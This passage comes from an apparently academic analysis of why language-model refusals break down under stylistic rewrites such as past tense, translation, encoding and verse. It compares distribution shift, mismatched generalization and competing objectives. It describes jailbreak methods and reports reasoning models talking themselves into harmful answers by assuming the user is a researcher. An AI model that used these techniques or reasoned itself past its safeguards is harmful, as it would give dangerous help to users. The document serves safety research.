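A single past-tense attempt succeeded 57% of the time on GPT-4o, so allowing twenty attempts inflates the attack success rate but does not account for this result. The choice of judge matters more than the number of attempts. With Llama-3 70B as the judge, the past-tense rate was 65% for GPT-4o and 25% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, still far above their rates of 1% and 0% for direct requests.

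Changing a request to the past tense requires no meter or metaphor and can keep the harmful words, so it avoids most of what makes verse hard to interpret. If refusals depended only on a request's content, such a small change should hardly matter. Andriushchenko and Flammarion conclude that past-tense requests lie outside the distribution of the refusal examples. Consistent with this, adding such requests to the refusal training removed most or all of the tense change's effect in GPT-3.5 Turbo.

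The rewording did change the task, however. Many of the original requests told the model to produce something, while the new versions asked how people had done such things in the past. A question about history may deserve a more generous answer. The future-tense requests are a partial control for this, since they were meant to be questions too. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 5% of the future-tense requests and 53% of the past-tense ones, so turning commands into questions cannot explain most of the past-tense effect in that model. The appendix prints the past-tense rewriting instructions in place of the future-tense ones, presumably by mistake, so it is hard to check how well the two sets matched in other ways.

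The past tense had the higher ASR in all ten models tested. Andriushchenko and Flammarion offer two hypotheses about why:

1. The fine-tuning data may contain a higher proportion of harmful requests about the future or about hypothetical events.
2. The model may interpret questions about the future as more harmful, and questions about the past as more benign.

They tested neither explanation. The first, that the training data has more harmful examples in the future tense, fits both versions of distribution shift. That would make harmful requests in the past tense comparatively rare, and it would also make the future tense a sign of harm. The second could be true whatever the safety data contains. Newspapers and history books often describe past crimes, so a model could learn in pretraining that questions about them are usually innocent.

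Later work found parts of a model that respond to tense. *ASGuard* (Park, Park and Kang, 2025) measured past-tense ASRs of 28 to 51% in four open-weight models, then looked for attention heads that were active mainly when the rewording succeeded. In Llama-3.1-8B, the output of a single head could be used to tell past from present tense with up to 77% accuracy. Switching off these heads lowered the ASR by 4 to 13 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with 1 or 2 points for random heads. Park and colleagues think the heads mark a request as a historical inquiry, but their measurements support only the more modest conclusion that information about tense contributes to the effect. In Llama, the ASR was still 29% with the heads switched off, down from 42%.

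### Why distance needs its own measure

Distribution shift should get worse the further a request is from the training data. By the most obvious measures, a Korean translation is much further from an English request than a past-tense version is, since it shares neither words nor script with the original. Yet models often still refuse translated requests. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on 572 harmful requests in 14 languages. Gemma-2 9B complied with 0.4% of them in English and with no more than 8% in any other language except Yoruba, where it complied with 57%. In the past-tense study, the same model's compliance rose from 0% to 74%. The two studies used different requests and judges, and the past-tense study allowed 20 attempts, but Park and colleagues also measured 38% compliance for this model in the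 past tense.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that a model may represent a request in much the same way in English and in German, so that a refusal learned in one language works in the other, while the past and present tenses need distinct representations because they mean different things. Wang and colleagues' results fit the claim about languages. When they removed the refusal direction they had found with English requests, refusals collapsed in the other languages as well. A similar test for tense would check whether a direction found with present-tense requests also controls refusals in the past tense.

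Transfer between languages has limits too. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 2% of the requests in English but 25% in Japanese and 29% in Korean. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added three languages with less training text. Qwen2.5-14B complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik. The rarity version fits this pattern, although these languages are rare in pretraining as well as in refusal training. Compliance here means only that the model did not refuse, and in Belarusian harmful answers were less common, at 16%.

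To test this theory, researchers have to measure how far each kind of rewrite is from the safety data without looking at its attack success rate, and then check whether that distance predicts the attack success rate. If they instead infer that the past tense is further from the safety data than German because it gets more harmful answers, no result could count against the theory.

Maia Polo and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages how much more probable each input is in use than in training:

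$$\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{use}}\,\|\,P_{\text{train}})=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_{\text{use}}}\!\left[\log\frac{P_{\text{use}}(x)}{P_{\text{train}}(x)}\right].$$

To estimate the ratio, they train a classifier to tell which of the two datasets an input came from. If the datasets are the same size, the estimated ratio is $\pi(x)/(1-\pi(x))$, where $\pi(x)$ is the classifier's probability that the input came from use. The calculation doesn't use refusals. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) found in *Failing Loudly* that such classifiers also tend to help in judging whether a shift is harmful.

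This measure cannot show which of two kinds of text is further from the safety data if the data contains neither. If it contains no poems and no Korean, for example, the ratio is infinite for both, and a good classifier would separate either from English prose almost perfectly.

A second option is to compare meanings. In *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024) use a separate language model to convert each request into a vector, and measure distance as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between vectors. They found that natural questions related to one a model refuses can still draw harmful answers, which is hard to explain if only inputs far from the safety data are dangerous. But a measure designed to track meaning may show almost no distance between a request and its stylistic rewrite.

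The best candidate is probably the distance between the tested model's internal states for two versions of a request, since this is what Andriushchenko and Flammarion's hypothesis is about. Researchers would have to choose the layer in advance, because picking the one that best predicts refusals would make the test circular again. They would also need rewordings at several distances from the original. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) used such a series to study over-refusal, rewording phrases from harmful training examples at three levels, each less similar to the original than the last. If researchers used harmful requests instead of harmless ones, distribution shift predicts that refusals would weaken from one level to the next.

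### What o1 noted before answering

OpenAI's o1 models, released in 2024, reasoned at length before answering and showed users a summary of the reasoning. Andriushchenko and Flammarion noticed that in successful attacks, the summary began with an acknowledgment that the past-tense request might be harmful, but the model often answered anyway because the request was about history.

A pure shift account does not predict a remark about harm, because the model would have no reason to make one if the request had simply fallen outside what it had learned to treat as harmful. This is a particular problem for the rarity version. The association version does better, because a model that puts the chance of harm at 17% might well mention the possibility and still answer. But the reason in the summaries was the historical subject, which is a judgment about what the user wanted and not only a reaction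 to an unfamiliar form.

This evidence is suggestive at best. Andriushchenko and Flammarion describe the pattern without counting how often it occurred, and a summary of a model's reasoning may omit what led to the answer. Some answers were also less harmful than the ASR implies. Many gave only general information, and the past-tense ASR was 50% for both o1 models when Llama-3 70B was the judge.

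The o1 models also had input filters, which blocked 78% of the present-tense requests on average but only 27% of the past-tense ones, so the filters shared the models' weakness. OpenAI may have trained the filters on data similar to the models' safety data, and the same distribution shift could then explain both failures. Alternatively, the filters and the models may both have treated questions about the past as less dangerous, as a human reviewer might.

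The rarity of a style is also not enough to predict how a model will err. The model might just as well refuse a poem unlike anything in its refusal training, or give a confused reply, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did give fewer harmful answers to poems than to prose. The rarity version predicts harmful answers only if we also assume that the model can still understand and answer requests in unfamiliar styles where its refusals fail.

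## The view that ability generalizes further than refusal (mismatched generalization)

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed a separate explanation centered on the extra assumption that the rarity version of distribution shift needs. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model learns to follow instructions in many forms in which it has never seen a refusal. In what they call *mismatched generalization*, the model's abilities carry over to a new kind of input but its refusals don't.

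A developer could check the data for distribution shift before training anything, but mismatched generalization is a property of a trained model, because it compares how far the model's learned abilities and refusals generalize. Suppose two models get the same safety training, all of it in prose, but only one had poetry in its pretraining data. A harmful request written as a poem is equally far from the safety data of both. Only the model that can process poems is able to give a harmful answer, so the mismatch account predicts harm from that model alone.

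A style can also be missing from the safety data without causing a mismatch. Gemma-2 9B kept refusing in nearly all the languages Wang and colleagues tried, though its refusal training may have been mostly in English.

### Four possible outcomes

A model may or may not understand a harmful request, and it may or may not refuse it.

| | Refuses | Does not refuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Understands the request** | The refusal has carried over | A competent harmful answer |
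| **Does not understand it** | A refusal triggered by something else, such as the odd form | A confused or irrelevant reply |

Mismatched generalization is about requests that the model understands and does not refuse. The ASR counts the harmful answers, but it doesn't distinguish between the other three outcomes, because a judge labels them all safe. A low ASR on requests in verse could therefore mean that the model refuses them reliably or that it often fails to understand them.

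Understanding a request here means working out what the user wants. Recognizing that fulfilling it would do harm is a further step, and a model could understand a request without taking that step.

Han, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, tested whether nine models that take video and speech as input refused harmful spoken requests. They separately tested whether each model understood the request by asking it what the user wanted to do, who might be hurt and how. The models answered half of the requests they understood, although they refused these more often than the rest (50% against 24%).

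Han and colleagues counted a request as understood only if the model also identified the harm, which is stricter than the mismatch account requires. By their standard, the small open-weight model Qwen2.5-Omni-3B neither understood nor refused 63% of the requests. Not all of these were failures of comprehension, because the model correctly identified what the user wanted in 75% of all requests. It refused only 13%, so in at least 62% of cases it identified what the user wanted and didn't refuse. The same subtraction gives at least 44% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. These figures show how often the models understood a request without refusing it, but they can't show that a rewrite causes this, because the study did not put the same requests in different styles.

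### What the account predicts

Let $u(s)$ be the share of harmful requests in style $s$ that a model understands, and $r(s)$ the share of those that it refuses. If it gives a harmful answer whenever it understands and doesn't refuse, and never otherwise, then

$$\mathrm{ASR}(s)=u(s)\,[1-r(s)].$$

Three predictions follow.

1. A rewrite that raises the ASR must lower $r$ while leaving $u$ fairly high. The model should therefore stay competent in the new style, and answer harmless requests in it about as well as it does in prose.
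2. More capable models understand more of the difficult styles. Their ASR in those styles should rise unless safety training raises $r$ as well.
3. When a style is too hard to read, $u$ is close to zero, so the model should give confused replies and little harm, even if it never refuses.

A more capable model may refuse a larger share of the harmful poems it understands and still have a higher attack success rate (ASR), because it understands more of them. Suppose one model understands 30% of harmful poems and refuses 20% of those, which gives an ASR of 24%. If a more capable model understands 90% and refuses 40% of those, its ASR is 54%.

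### Encoded text in 2023

Wei and colleagues had good evidence for the third prediction. They gave GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo 32 harmful requests in a standard computer encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits, and labeled every reply by hand as harmful, a refusal or unclear. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of the encoded requests, compared with 3% in plain text. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker model, gave harmful answers to 3% of the encoded requests, and 91% of its replies were unclear. It also failed a harmless question in the same encoding, so its ASR was low because it couldn't read the requests.

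The comparison also fits the second prediction, since only the model that could read the encoding was vulnerable. But more capable models aren't always easier to attack. Role-playing attacks, which were written in ordinary English that both models could follow, worked better on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The evidence that refusals fail to carry over to encoded requests is weaker than it looks, because in the main test the models also encoded their answers. When Wei and colleagues encoded only the request, GPT-4 refused 88% of the time and gave harmful answers to three of 32 requests, compared with one when the requests were in plain text. Its refusals had mostly carried over, and much of the attack's success depended on the answer being encoded too. Wei and colleagues suggest that what a model has already written affects whether it refuses, which is closer to the competing objectives explanation. They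 could not inspect the companies' training data, and they describe their confirmation of both hypotheses as indirect.

### When only the form of the answer changes

*Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) tests how the form of the answer affects refusals. The researchers built 15,401 pairs of harmful requests about images. Both requests in a pair had the same image and question, but one asked for an answer in words and the other for a point or box marking the answer on the image. They tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

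Every model refused less often when asked for a point or box than when asked to answer in words. For requests involving direct harm, the average refusal rate was 63% in words and 19% with a point or box. To check whether this was only because the models had no way to refuse with a point or box, the researchers told four of them that they could refuse by returning dummy coordinates. All four still refused less often than they did in words.

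They also measured ability separately, which is needed to test the mismatch account. On a test with harmless images, the open-weight model Qwen3-VL-8B marked the right place 65.5% of the time, so it had learned the skill. Its refusal rate for directly harmful requests fell from 78% in words to 10% with boxes.

The researchers then fine-tuned this model to refuse different sets of harmful requests. When all the training requests asked for an answer in words, the model's refusal rate for directly harmful requests rose to 87% if they asked for words but fell to 2% if they asked for boxes. When all the training requests asked for a point or box, the rate rose to above 90% for both. This supports the idea that a refusal learned on one kind of request may not carry over to another, but training on points or boxes did carry over to words, and the account doesn't explain the difference. The words-only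 training data also still included ordinary examples of finding objects, which may have taught the model to always provide a box when asked for one.

Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, found a similar gap in seven recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The models refused 73% of dangerous instructions when a user asked for the steps in text, but 19% when they controlled a simulated robot arm. Telling them what the objects were did not help.

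Not all of these failures were cases of mismatch. In runs with a real robot, the models sometimes misidentified an object, so they failed to understand the situation. At other times they named the object correctly but did not mention the danger. In the 174 runs where a model complied with an instruction to put a can of compressed air on a burner, it never mentioned pressure, fire or explosion, although the same models cite those hazards in text. Sun and colleagues used only five instructions, each worded one way, so the exact rates could easily change with other tasks.

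Both studies changed what the model had to produce, while a stylistic rewrite is meant to change only how the user asks. The evidence on models' competence with verse is indirect. A model can hardly give specific harmful instructions in reply to a poem without understanding it, so many of the harmful answers in the poetry study must have come from poems the models understood. But some of those answers may have been only compliant engagement, and the study had no harmless poems, so no one can calculate $u$ from it.

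### Model size

Researchers have often used size as a stand-in for ability when testing the second prediction. Bisconti and colleagues found that smaller models often resisted harmful poems better, and suggest that a small model may fail to decode the metaphors or may refuse by default when an input looks strange. Both outcomes are in the bottom row of the table above, and labels of "safe" and "unsafe" can't distinguish them from an informed refusal. Bisconti and colleagues also found that a model's provider predicted its vulnerability better than its size did.

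Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2026) used stories instead of poems in a follow-up, *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales*. They found no clear effect of model size and suggested that mismatched generalization and competing objectives probably act together in both cases.

Studies of other jailbreaks disagree about how model size affects resistance. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (Pal, 2026) cites tests that showed no link between size and resistance within model families, and an attack that worked better on the larger models in one group. In Pal's own study, larger models were safer within both families tested. Pal gave twelve models 400 harmful requests, first plain and then inside published jailbreak texts. In the Qwen2.5 family, the ASR with the jailbreak texts fell from 71% at 0.5 billion parameters to 13% at 72 billion. The share of replies that neither clearly refused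 nor clearly complied also fell, from 31% to 1%. The smallest model was therefore both the most confused and the most harmful. Poor comprehension did not protect it, probably because most of these jailbreaks are in ordinary language, which even a small model can partly follow.

Pal also asked whether the jailbreaks affected large models less, or whether these models only started from a lower rate. If $p_1$ is the ASR for plain requests and $p_2$ the ASR for altered ones, the *log-odds shift* is

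$$\log\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}-\log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}.$$

A shift of 2 multiplies a model's odds of giving a harmful answer by about 7, whatever its starting odds. Pal found that jailbreaks caused shifts between 1.7 and 2.9 in all twelve models, with little difference between small and large ones after allowing for judging errors. However, the small models ran in compressed form on local hardware and the larger ones on hosted services, so size wasn't the only difference between them.

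The same formula gives a different pattern for the poetry study. The table compares a smaller and a larger model from each family, using product tier to judge size where the company does not publish it.

| Smaller / larger model | Rise in ASR, smaller (points) | Rise in ASR, larger (points) | Log-odds shift, smaller | Log-odds shift, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano / GPT-5 | 0.7 | 5.1 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
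| gpt-oss-20b / 120b | 19.4 | 8.1 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 / Opus 4.1 | −1.7 | 3.4 | −1.3 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite / Pro | 56.1 | 56.6 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-32B / Max | 59.4 | 52.5 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout / Maverick | 38.1 | 38.3 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 / Large | 43.5 | 48.6 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| Grok 4 Fast / Grok 4 | 27.7 | 18.4 | 1.9 | 1.0 |

Verse multiplied the odds of a harmful answer by about 12 for the larger gpt-oss model and by about 7.5 for the smaller one. The two models therefore aren't a counterexample when the effect is measured in log-odds, though they look like one in percentage points. The larger model still had the lower ASR in verse because its ASR in prose was under 1%.

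The larger model had the larger shift in six of the eight families. The mismatch account predicts this if verse is harder to read than an ordinary jailbreak, but the evidence is weak. If size made no difference, the larger model would still have the larger shift in six or more of eight families about 14% of the time. The shift is also sensitive to judging errors when the starting rate is low, since an ASR of 0.8% means about ten harmful answers among 1,200.

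The ideal comparison would hold the training recipe fixed and vary only the model's size. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) comes close, with very small models. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average vulnerability to jailbreaks fell from 0.78 at 150 million parameters to 0.70 at 300 million and 0.49 at a billion. This score mostly reflects how often the models failed to refuse, so it could count many useless replies.

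Model size is a poor guide to ASR when models are trained with different recipes. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found a correlation of −0.64 between size and ASR across seven models, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). A 3-billion-parameter Llama model had an ASR of 31%, half that of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

None of this refutes the second prediction, because it fits either result. Larger models could be more vulnerable because safety training failed to keep pace, or less vulnerable because it did keep pace. To remove the circularity, researchers would have to measure the safety training independently, for example by counting the styles that its refusals cover. Wei and colleagues argue for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a filter,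 for example, can't flag a message it can't decode. This is sensible advice to developers, but it doesn't provide a way to measure whether a model has reached parity.

### Whether "mismatch" explains anything

A skeptic could object that the account only redescribes the failure. According to the account, a model answers a harmful request written as a poem because its ability to answer extended to the poem and its refusals did not, but we already knew that the model had answered and had not refused.

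The objection holds for some uses of the term. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) defines mismatched generalization as the part of the pretraining data's range that the alignment data does not cover, which makes mismatch a statement about data again. The paper adds a third weakness, lack of robustness, for kinds of harmful request that the alignment data covers with too few examples. The difference between no examples and too few resembles the one Yang and colleagues drew between attribute generalization and attribute imbalance.

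Their classification does usefully distinguish input mismatch from output mismatch. In an input mismatch, the safety data does not cover the request. In an output mismatch, the data may cover the request, but something about how the model produces its answer keeps it from refusing. Wei and colleagues' results with encoded text suggest that this distinction matters, because GPT-4 usually refused when only the request was encoded.

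The categories are much less useful for finding the cause of a particular failure. Wei and colleagues count replacing a sensitive word with a synonym as mismatched generalization. Peláez-González and colleagues put synonyms and paraphrases under lack of robustness, and prompts that change the narrative style under competing objectives. A harmful poem could do all of these at once. Both schemes are meant to sort attacks by the weakness they exploit, but neither provides a way to tell which weakness a particular poem exploited.

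Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) present the success of combined jailbreaks on one open-weight model as support for mismatched generalization in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, but they did not measure comprehension. They suggest that the attacks overload the model's safety reasoning, which would fit attention dilution at least as well as mismatched generalization.

The account does explain something when researchers measure comprehension separately from refusals. To estimate $u$, they could ask a model to restate in prose harmless poems that are as difficult as the harmful ones. The account then predicts that, among models with similar safety training, those that read verse better should give more harmful answers to harmful requests in verse. If the ASR were just as high in models that can't understand the poems, something other than the ability to read verse would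 have to explain their answers.

Even a successful prediction would not explain why refusals generalize less well than abilities do. Wei and colleagues think it is because safety training covers a narrower range of text, which is distribution shift again. But a model's tendency to refuse could also carry over to the new style and be outweighed there by a stronger tendency to answer. VisionReasoner-7B, another model that Shayegani and colleagues tested, may be an example. On requests that invited social stereotypes, its written reasoning favored refusing 64.5% of the time, but its final answer still marked a target on the image in over 99% of cases.

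## The view that helpfulness outweighs refusal (competing objectives)

Wei and colleagues use the term *competing objectives* for failures in which a model's tendency to answer outweighs its tendency to refuse, as may have happened in VisionReasoner-7B. Developers train the same model to continue text, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. When a request is harmful, the first two kinds of training favor an answer, while the third favors a refusal. A prompt that strengthens the tendency to answer can therefore get a harmful answer even from a model that recognizes the harm as well as ever.

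### Where the conflict comes from

Wei and colleagues think the root cause is probably the training objective, which would mean that more data and larger models won't remove the conflict. Their example is InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model. In its RLHF stage, the developers rewarded good replies, but they also penalized changes from the model they had started with and kept some pretraining going. In simplified form, this training looks for the model $\pi$ that maximizes

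$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\log \pi(z)],$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward for reply $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_0$ is the model before this stage, $z$ is pretraining text, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the weight of the other two terms. Without the pretraining term, the best possible model has a simple form:

$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

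Suppose the model can only refuse a request or answer it. The log-odds of refusal are then

$$\log\frac{\pi(\text{refuse})}{\pi(\text{answer})}=\underbrace{\frac{r(\text{refuse})-r(\text{answer})}{\beta}}_{H}-\underbrace{\log\frac{\pi_0(\text{answer})}{\pi_0(\text{refuse})}}_{T}.$$

The harm signal $H$ is large when the reward clearly favors refusing. The task pull $T$ is how strongly the model leaned toward answering before this stage. Any bonus for helpfulness in the reward also belongs in $T$. A real model only approximates this formula, and the approximation is probably worst on requests unlike those in its training. But the formula shows why a leaning toward answering can survive RLHF, since $T$ stays in the equation however long training lasts.

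The table gives three cases with invented values. The share of refusals is $1/(1+e^{-(H-T)})$.

| Case | Harm signal | Task pull | Log-odds of refusal | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3 | 1 | 2 | 88% |
| Rewrite that weakens recognition of harm | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Rewrite that strengthens the task pull | 3 | 3 | 0 | 50% |

If every reply that isn't a refusal is harmful, both rewrites have an attack success rate (ASR) of 50%. A rewrite that did a little of each, with a harm signal of 2 and a task pull of 2, would also have an ASR of 50%. Under the distribution shift and mismatched generalization explanations, the harm signal weakens in an unfamiliar style, so ASR alone cannot distinguish them from competing objectives. Researchers have to measure the harm signal or the task pull in some other way.

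The formula may also partly explain why some companies' models seemed to resist verse. If the harm signal were 6 instead of 3, the same increase in pull would raise the rate of harmful answers only from 0.7% to 4.7%. In the poetry study, verse raised the log-odds of a harmful answer by about 2.2 based on the average rates for all 25 models, by 1.6 for OpenAI's models and by 0.9 for Anthropic's. A low starting rate may therefore explain much of the apparent resistance of OpenAI's models, but it explains less of the resistance of Anthropic's.

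### Instructions that a refusal would break

Wei and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-4 with the same 32 harmful requests as in their encoding test. They added an instruction to each request about how to word the reply, which GPT-4 would have broken by giving a typical refusal. With one such instruction, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 22% of the requests, compared with 6% for a version it could easily have followed while refusing. With another pair of instructions, the rates were 25% and 0%.

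The first difference, seven requests against two, could be chance. The second, eight against none, is hard to attribute to chance, but its control instruction encouraged apologies and caveats, which probably pushed GPT-4 toward refusing. A fairer comparison is with the requests on their own, where GPT-4 answered one.

Wei and colleagues think such prompts work in two steps. The model follows the added instruction because its training penalized refusing harmless instructions. Pretraining then makes it unlikely to refuse after that, because in ordinary text a refusal seldom follows an opening that agrees to help.

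This is good evidence that a prompt can make helpfulness and refusal conflict, but much weaker evidence about style, because a request written as a poem contains no rule that a refusal would break.

### How verse could strengthen the pull

In pretraining text, a poem is usually followed by more verse or commentary, and hardly ever by a refusal. Instruction tuning may then add examples of good replies that explain or continue a poem. Both could make a model more likely to engage with a request in verse. In their follow-up on stories, Bisconti and colleagues suggest that poems lead models to put helpfulness and literary interpretation ahead of safety. This is their interpretation of the success rates, and they did not measure either tendency.

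The pull toward answering is unlikely to come from the chance to write verse. The poems that Sorokoletova and colleagues tested were meant to request answers that did not rhyme, so Qwen3-14B had little to compose. It still had to interpret the poems, but if interpretation created the pull, a poem with less figurative language should have drawn more refusals. Cutting the purely figurative passages from one poem did not bring back a refusal. One poem is weak evidence, but the vocabulary test also suggests that interpretation is not the cause, since explicit terms changed the safety labels even though the model still had verse to interpret.

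Wei and colleagues tested nearly the reverse of a verse rewrite by leaving each harmful request in prose and asking for several harmless poems along with the answer. GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 each gave harmful answers to four of the 32 requests, up from one for GPT-4 and none for Claude. Asking for literary work may therefore make models somewhat more likely to comply, but the numbers are tiny, and the extra tasks also made the prompt longer and gave the model other things to attend to.

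### Safety heads and continuation heads

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, looked for the competition inside two open-weight models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They gave the models each harmful request in two layouts, one that prompted a reply and one that prompted the model to continue text that had already begun. The models gave many more harmful answers with the second layout. The wording was the same in both, so these were not stylistic rewrites.

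The researchers used *path patching* to find the attention heads responsible. They copied the output of a single head from a run on one version into a run on the other, left everything else unchanged, and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. Most heads in Llama-2 had little effect, except for a few in the middle and later layers that had a large one. The paper's formula for scoring the heads does not match its description of which run supplied the copied output. This is presumably a mistake, and the later tests measured ASR directly.

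Deng and colleagues next switched off each of the ten highest-scoring heads in turn. They called a head a *safety head* if the ASR rose without it, and a *continuation head* if the ASR fell. They then multiplied the outputs of heads of each kind by five. The table shows the ASR in Llama-2 on three benchmarks, all with the layout that invited continuation.

| Benchmark | Unchanged | Three safety heads amplified | Three continuation heads amplified |
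|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 16.0% | 4.4% | 64.2% |
| JailbreakBench | 26% | 16% | 63% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 58% | 16% | 92% |

Three of the model's 1,024 heads could thus move the ASR on AdvBench from 16% to either 4.4% or 64.2%. The choice of heads also matters. When Deng and colleagues steered the model with both kinds of head at once, the ASR on MaliciousInstruct fell from 58% to 10%, but when they used randomly chosen heads, it fell only to 53%. They cut off every answer after 32 tokens, roughly two dozen words, so these rates mostly reflect how the answers began.

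The results show that some heads favor refusing and others favor answering. The name "continuation head" implies more than that, because switching off a head would also lower the ASR if the head carried information that made the request seem harmless. The tense heads that Park and colleagues found would pass the same test.

If the continuation heads produced a general tendency to do what the user asks, steering against them should make a model worse at following harmless instructions. On a standard test of instruction following, Llama-2 lost 1.8 points with the chosen heads and 2.8 with random ones, while Qwen2.5 lost 10.9 points with the chosen heads and 7.4 with random ones. This is weak evidence for a general tendency, and the losses are hard to attribute to the continuation heads because the steering also amplified safety heads.

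Deng and colleagues also tested what the safety heads do. They told the models to reverse their usual replies by accepting harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. A model that merely tends to refuse would get the harmful requests wrong. In Llama-2, switching off safety heads cut the share of harmful requests judged correctly from 89% to 51.5%, and amplifying them raised it to 96.2%. In Qwen2.5, switching them off changed nothing, while amplifying them cut the share from 97.1% to 44.6%. The researchers conclude that the safety heads mainly help Llama-2 recognize harm but mainly produce refusals in Qwen2.5.

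In Llama-2, the safety heads seem to contribute to the harm signal. A poem that weakened their response would make the model more likely to answer, even if the pull toward doing the task didn't increase. Repeating the experiment on matched prose and verse could show which kind of head responds differently to verse. Deng and colleagues leave other types of jailbreak to future work.

### More compliance after harmless training

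Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, gave the same 313 plainly worded harmful requests to open-weight models before and after training on reasoning in subjects such as math and code. This training teaches a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. The ASR was under 5% before the training and between 60 and 95% after it. The judge's threshold was low, at 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, but it was the same for both sets of models.

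The models could still recognize harmful requests. When Yong and Bach asked them to classify the same requests, they labeled 95 to 99% as unsafe. Many still reasoned their way to answering, for example by assuming that the user was a researcher or was writing fiction. Yong and Bach call this *self-jailbreaking*. It occurred in 20 to 60% of the successful cases, depending on the model, and in over 85% of those occurrences the reasoning also correctly described the request as harmful. The s1.1 models, at least, did not copy these justifications from their training examples, because their public training data contained none of the usual phrases.

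To see what had changed, the researchers found two directions in the internal states of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one for compliance and one for perceived harm. They used these directions to study s1.1-7B, a version of the model trained further on 1,000 reasoning examples. At the end of a harmful request, before any reasoning, the original model's state lay far toward refusal on the compliance direction, while that of s1.1-7B lay far toward compliance. This difference appeared without any rewording of the requests, and it is what we would expect if the further training had strengthened the model's tendency to carry out tasks.

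The harm signal also changed once the reasoning began. In 102 hand-labeled cases, Yong and Bach measured both directions before and after a self-jailbreaking sentence. They then had the model rewrite the sentence until it contained no excuse, and measured again.

| Sentence | Change in compliance | Change in perceived harm |
|---|---|---|
| With the excuse | +3.1 | −2.9 |
| Rewritten without it | −0.2 | +0.1 |

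Since everything before the excuse was the same, the excuse itself caused the changes. But it raised compliance and lowered perceived harm by almost the same amount, so this is not a pure case of competing objectives. If the two directions overlap, the two figures may partly measure the same change. After the excuse, pushing the state either back toward perceived harm or away from compliance restored refusals. The formula predicts both results, because refusal depends only on the difference between $H$ and $T$.

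The study's best evidence that helpfulness competes with refusal comes from its fix. When Yong and Bach added as few as 50 safety examples to s1.1-7B's training data, the retrained model refused over 95% of harmful requests and reasoned about as well as before. Excuses still appeared in about 37% of its safe replies, but its compliance score had fallen, and the excuses were no longer enough to produce a harmful answer.

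A stylistic rewrite could supply the kind of excuse that these models generated themselves. A question in the past tense suggests an interest in history, and a poem suggests a creative exercise. This idea fits the summaries of o1's reasoning, where the historical subject appears as a reason to answer. But if excuses in a rewrite work as they did in s1.1-7B, they both raise compliance and lower the perceived harm.

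### Rewrites that add no task

If stylistic rewrites worked in general by giving the model a stronger pull toward doing the task, a rewrite that adds no task should have little effect. Putting a request in the past tense adds no task, and may even remove one by turning a command into a question. Yet Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it raised the attack success rate on all ten models they tested, even though they deliberately left out the kind of added instructions that Wei and colleagues had used.

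The attack worked less well on subjects such as harassment and disinformation. They think this is probably because those requests contain more telltale words. This again points to recognition of harm as the explanation, since nothing suggests that the past tense increases the model's inclination to help any less on those subjects.

A defender of competing objectives could reply that pretraining makes a model more inclined to answer questions about the past, even if those questions add no task. The past tense would then have to increase that inclination much more than the future tense does, at least in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which gave harmful answers far more often when requests were in the past tense. Researchers could test this in an open model by measuring how inclined it is to answer each version of a request before refusal training. If it is no more inclined to answer the past-tense version,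 the reply fails.

The style phrases that Xiao and colleagues added to harmful subjects seem to fit this account better. Asking for a list, which takes almost no extra work, raised the average attack success rate by only 1.5 points, far less than asking for a poem. But a poem may also be less dangerous than a list, which could explain the difference.

Even a trivial phrase can matter if it turns a bare subject into an instruction, as may have happened in the same researchers' style-stripping test. The effect would be a case of competing objectives, since the phrase gives the model a task. It would not depend on the literary appeal of a style, and it could not explain why a poem succeeds where a prose request with a clear instruction fails.

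### How far the objectives really conflict

Helpfulness and safety conflict less than the name "competing objectives" suggests. An ideal model would refuse every harmful request and answer every harmless one, without sacrificing either aim. A developer faces a trade-off mainly when the model can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Strengthening the model's tendency to do what it is asked then reduces over-refusal but also leads to more harmful answers.
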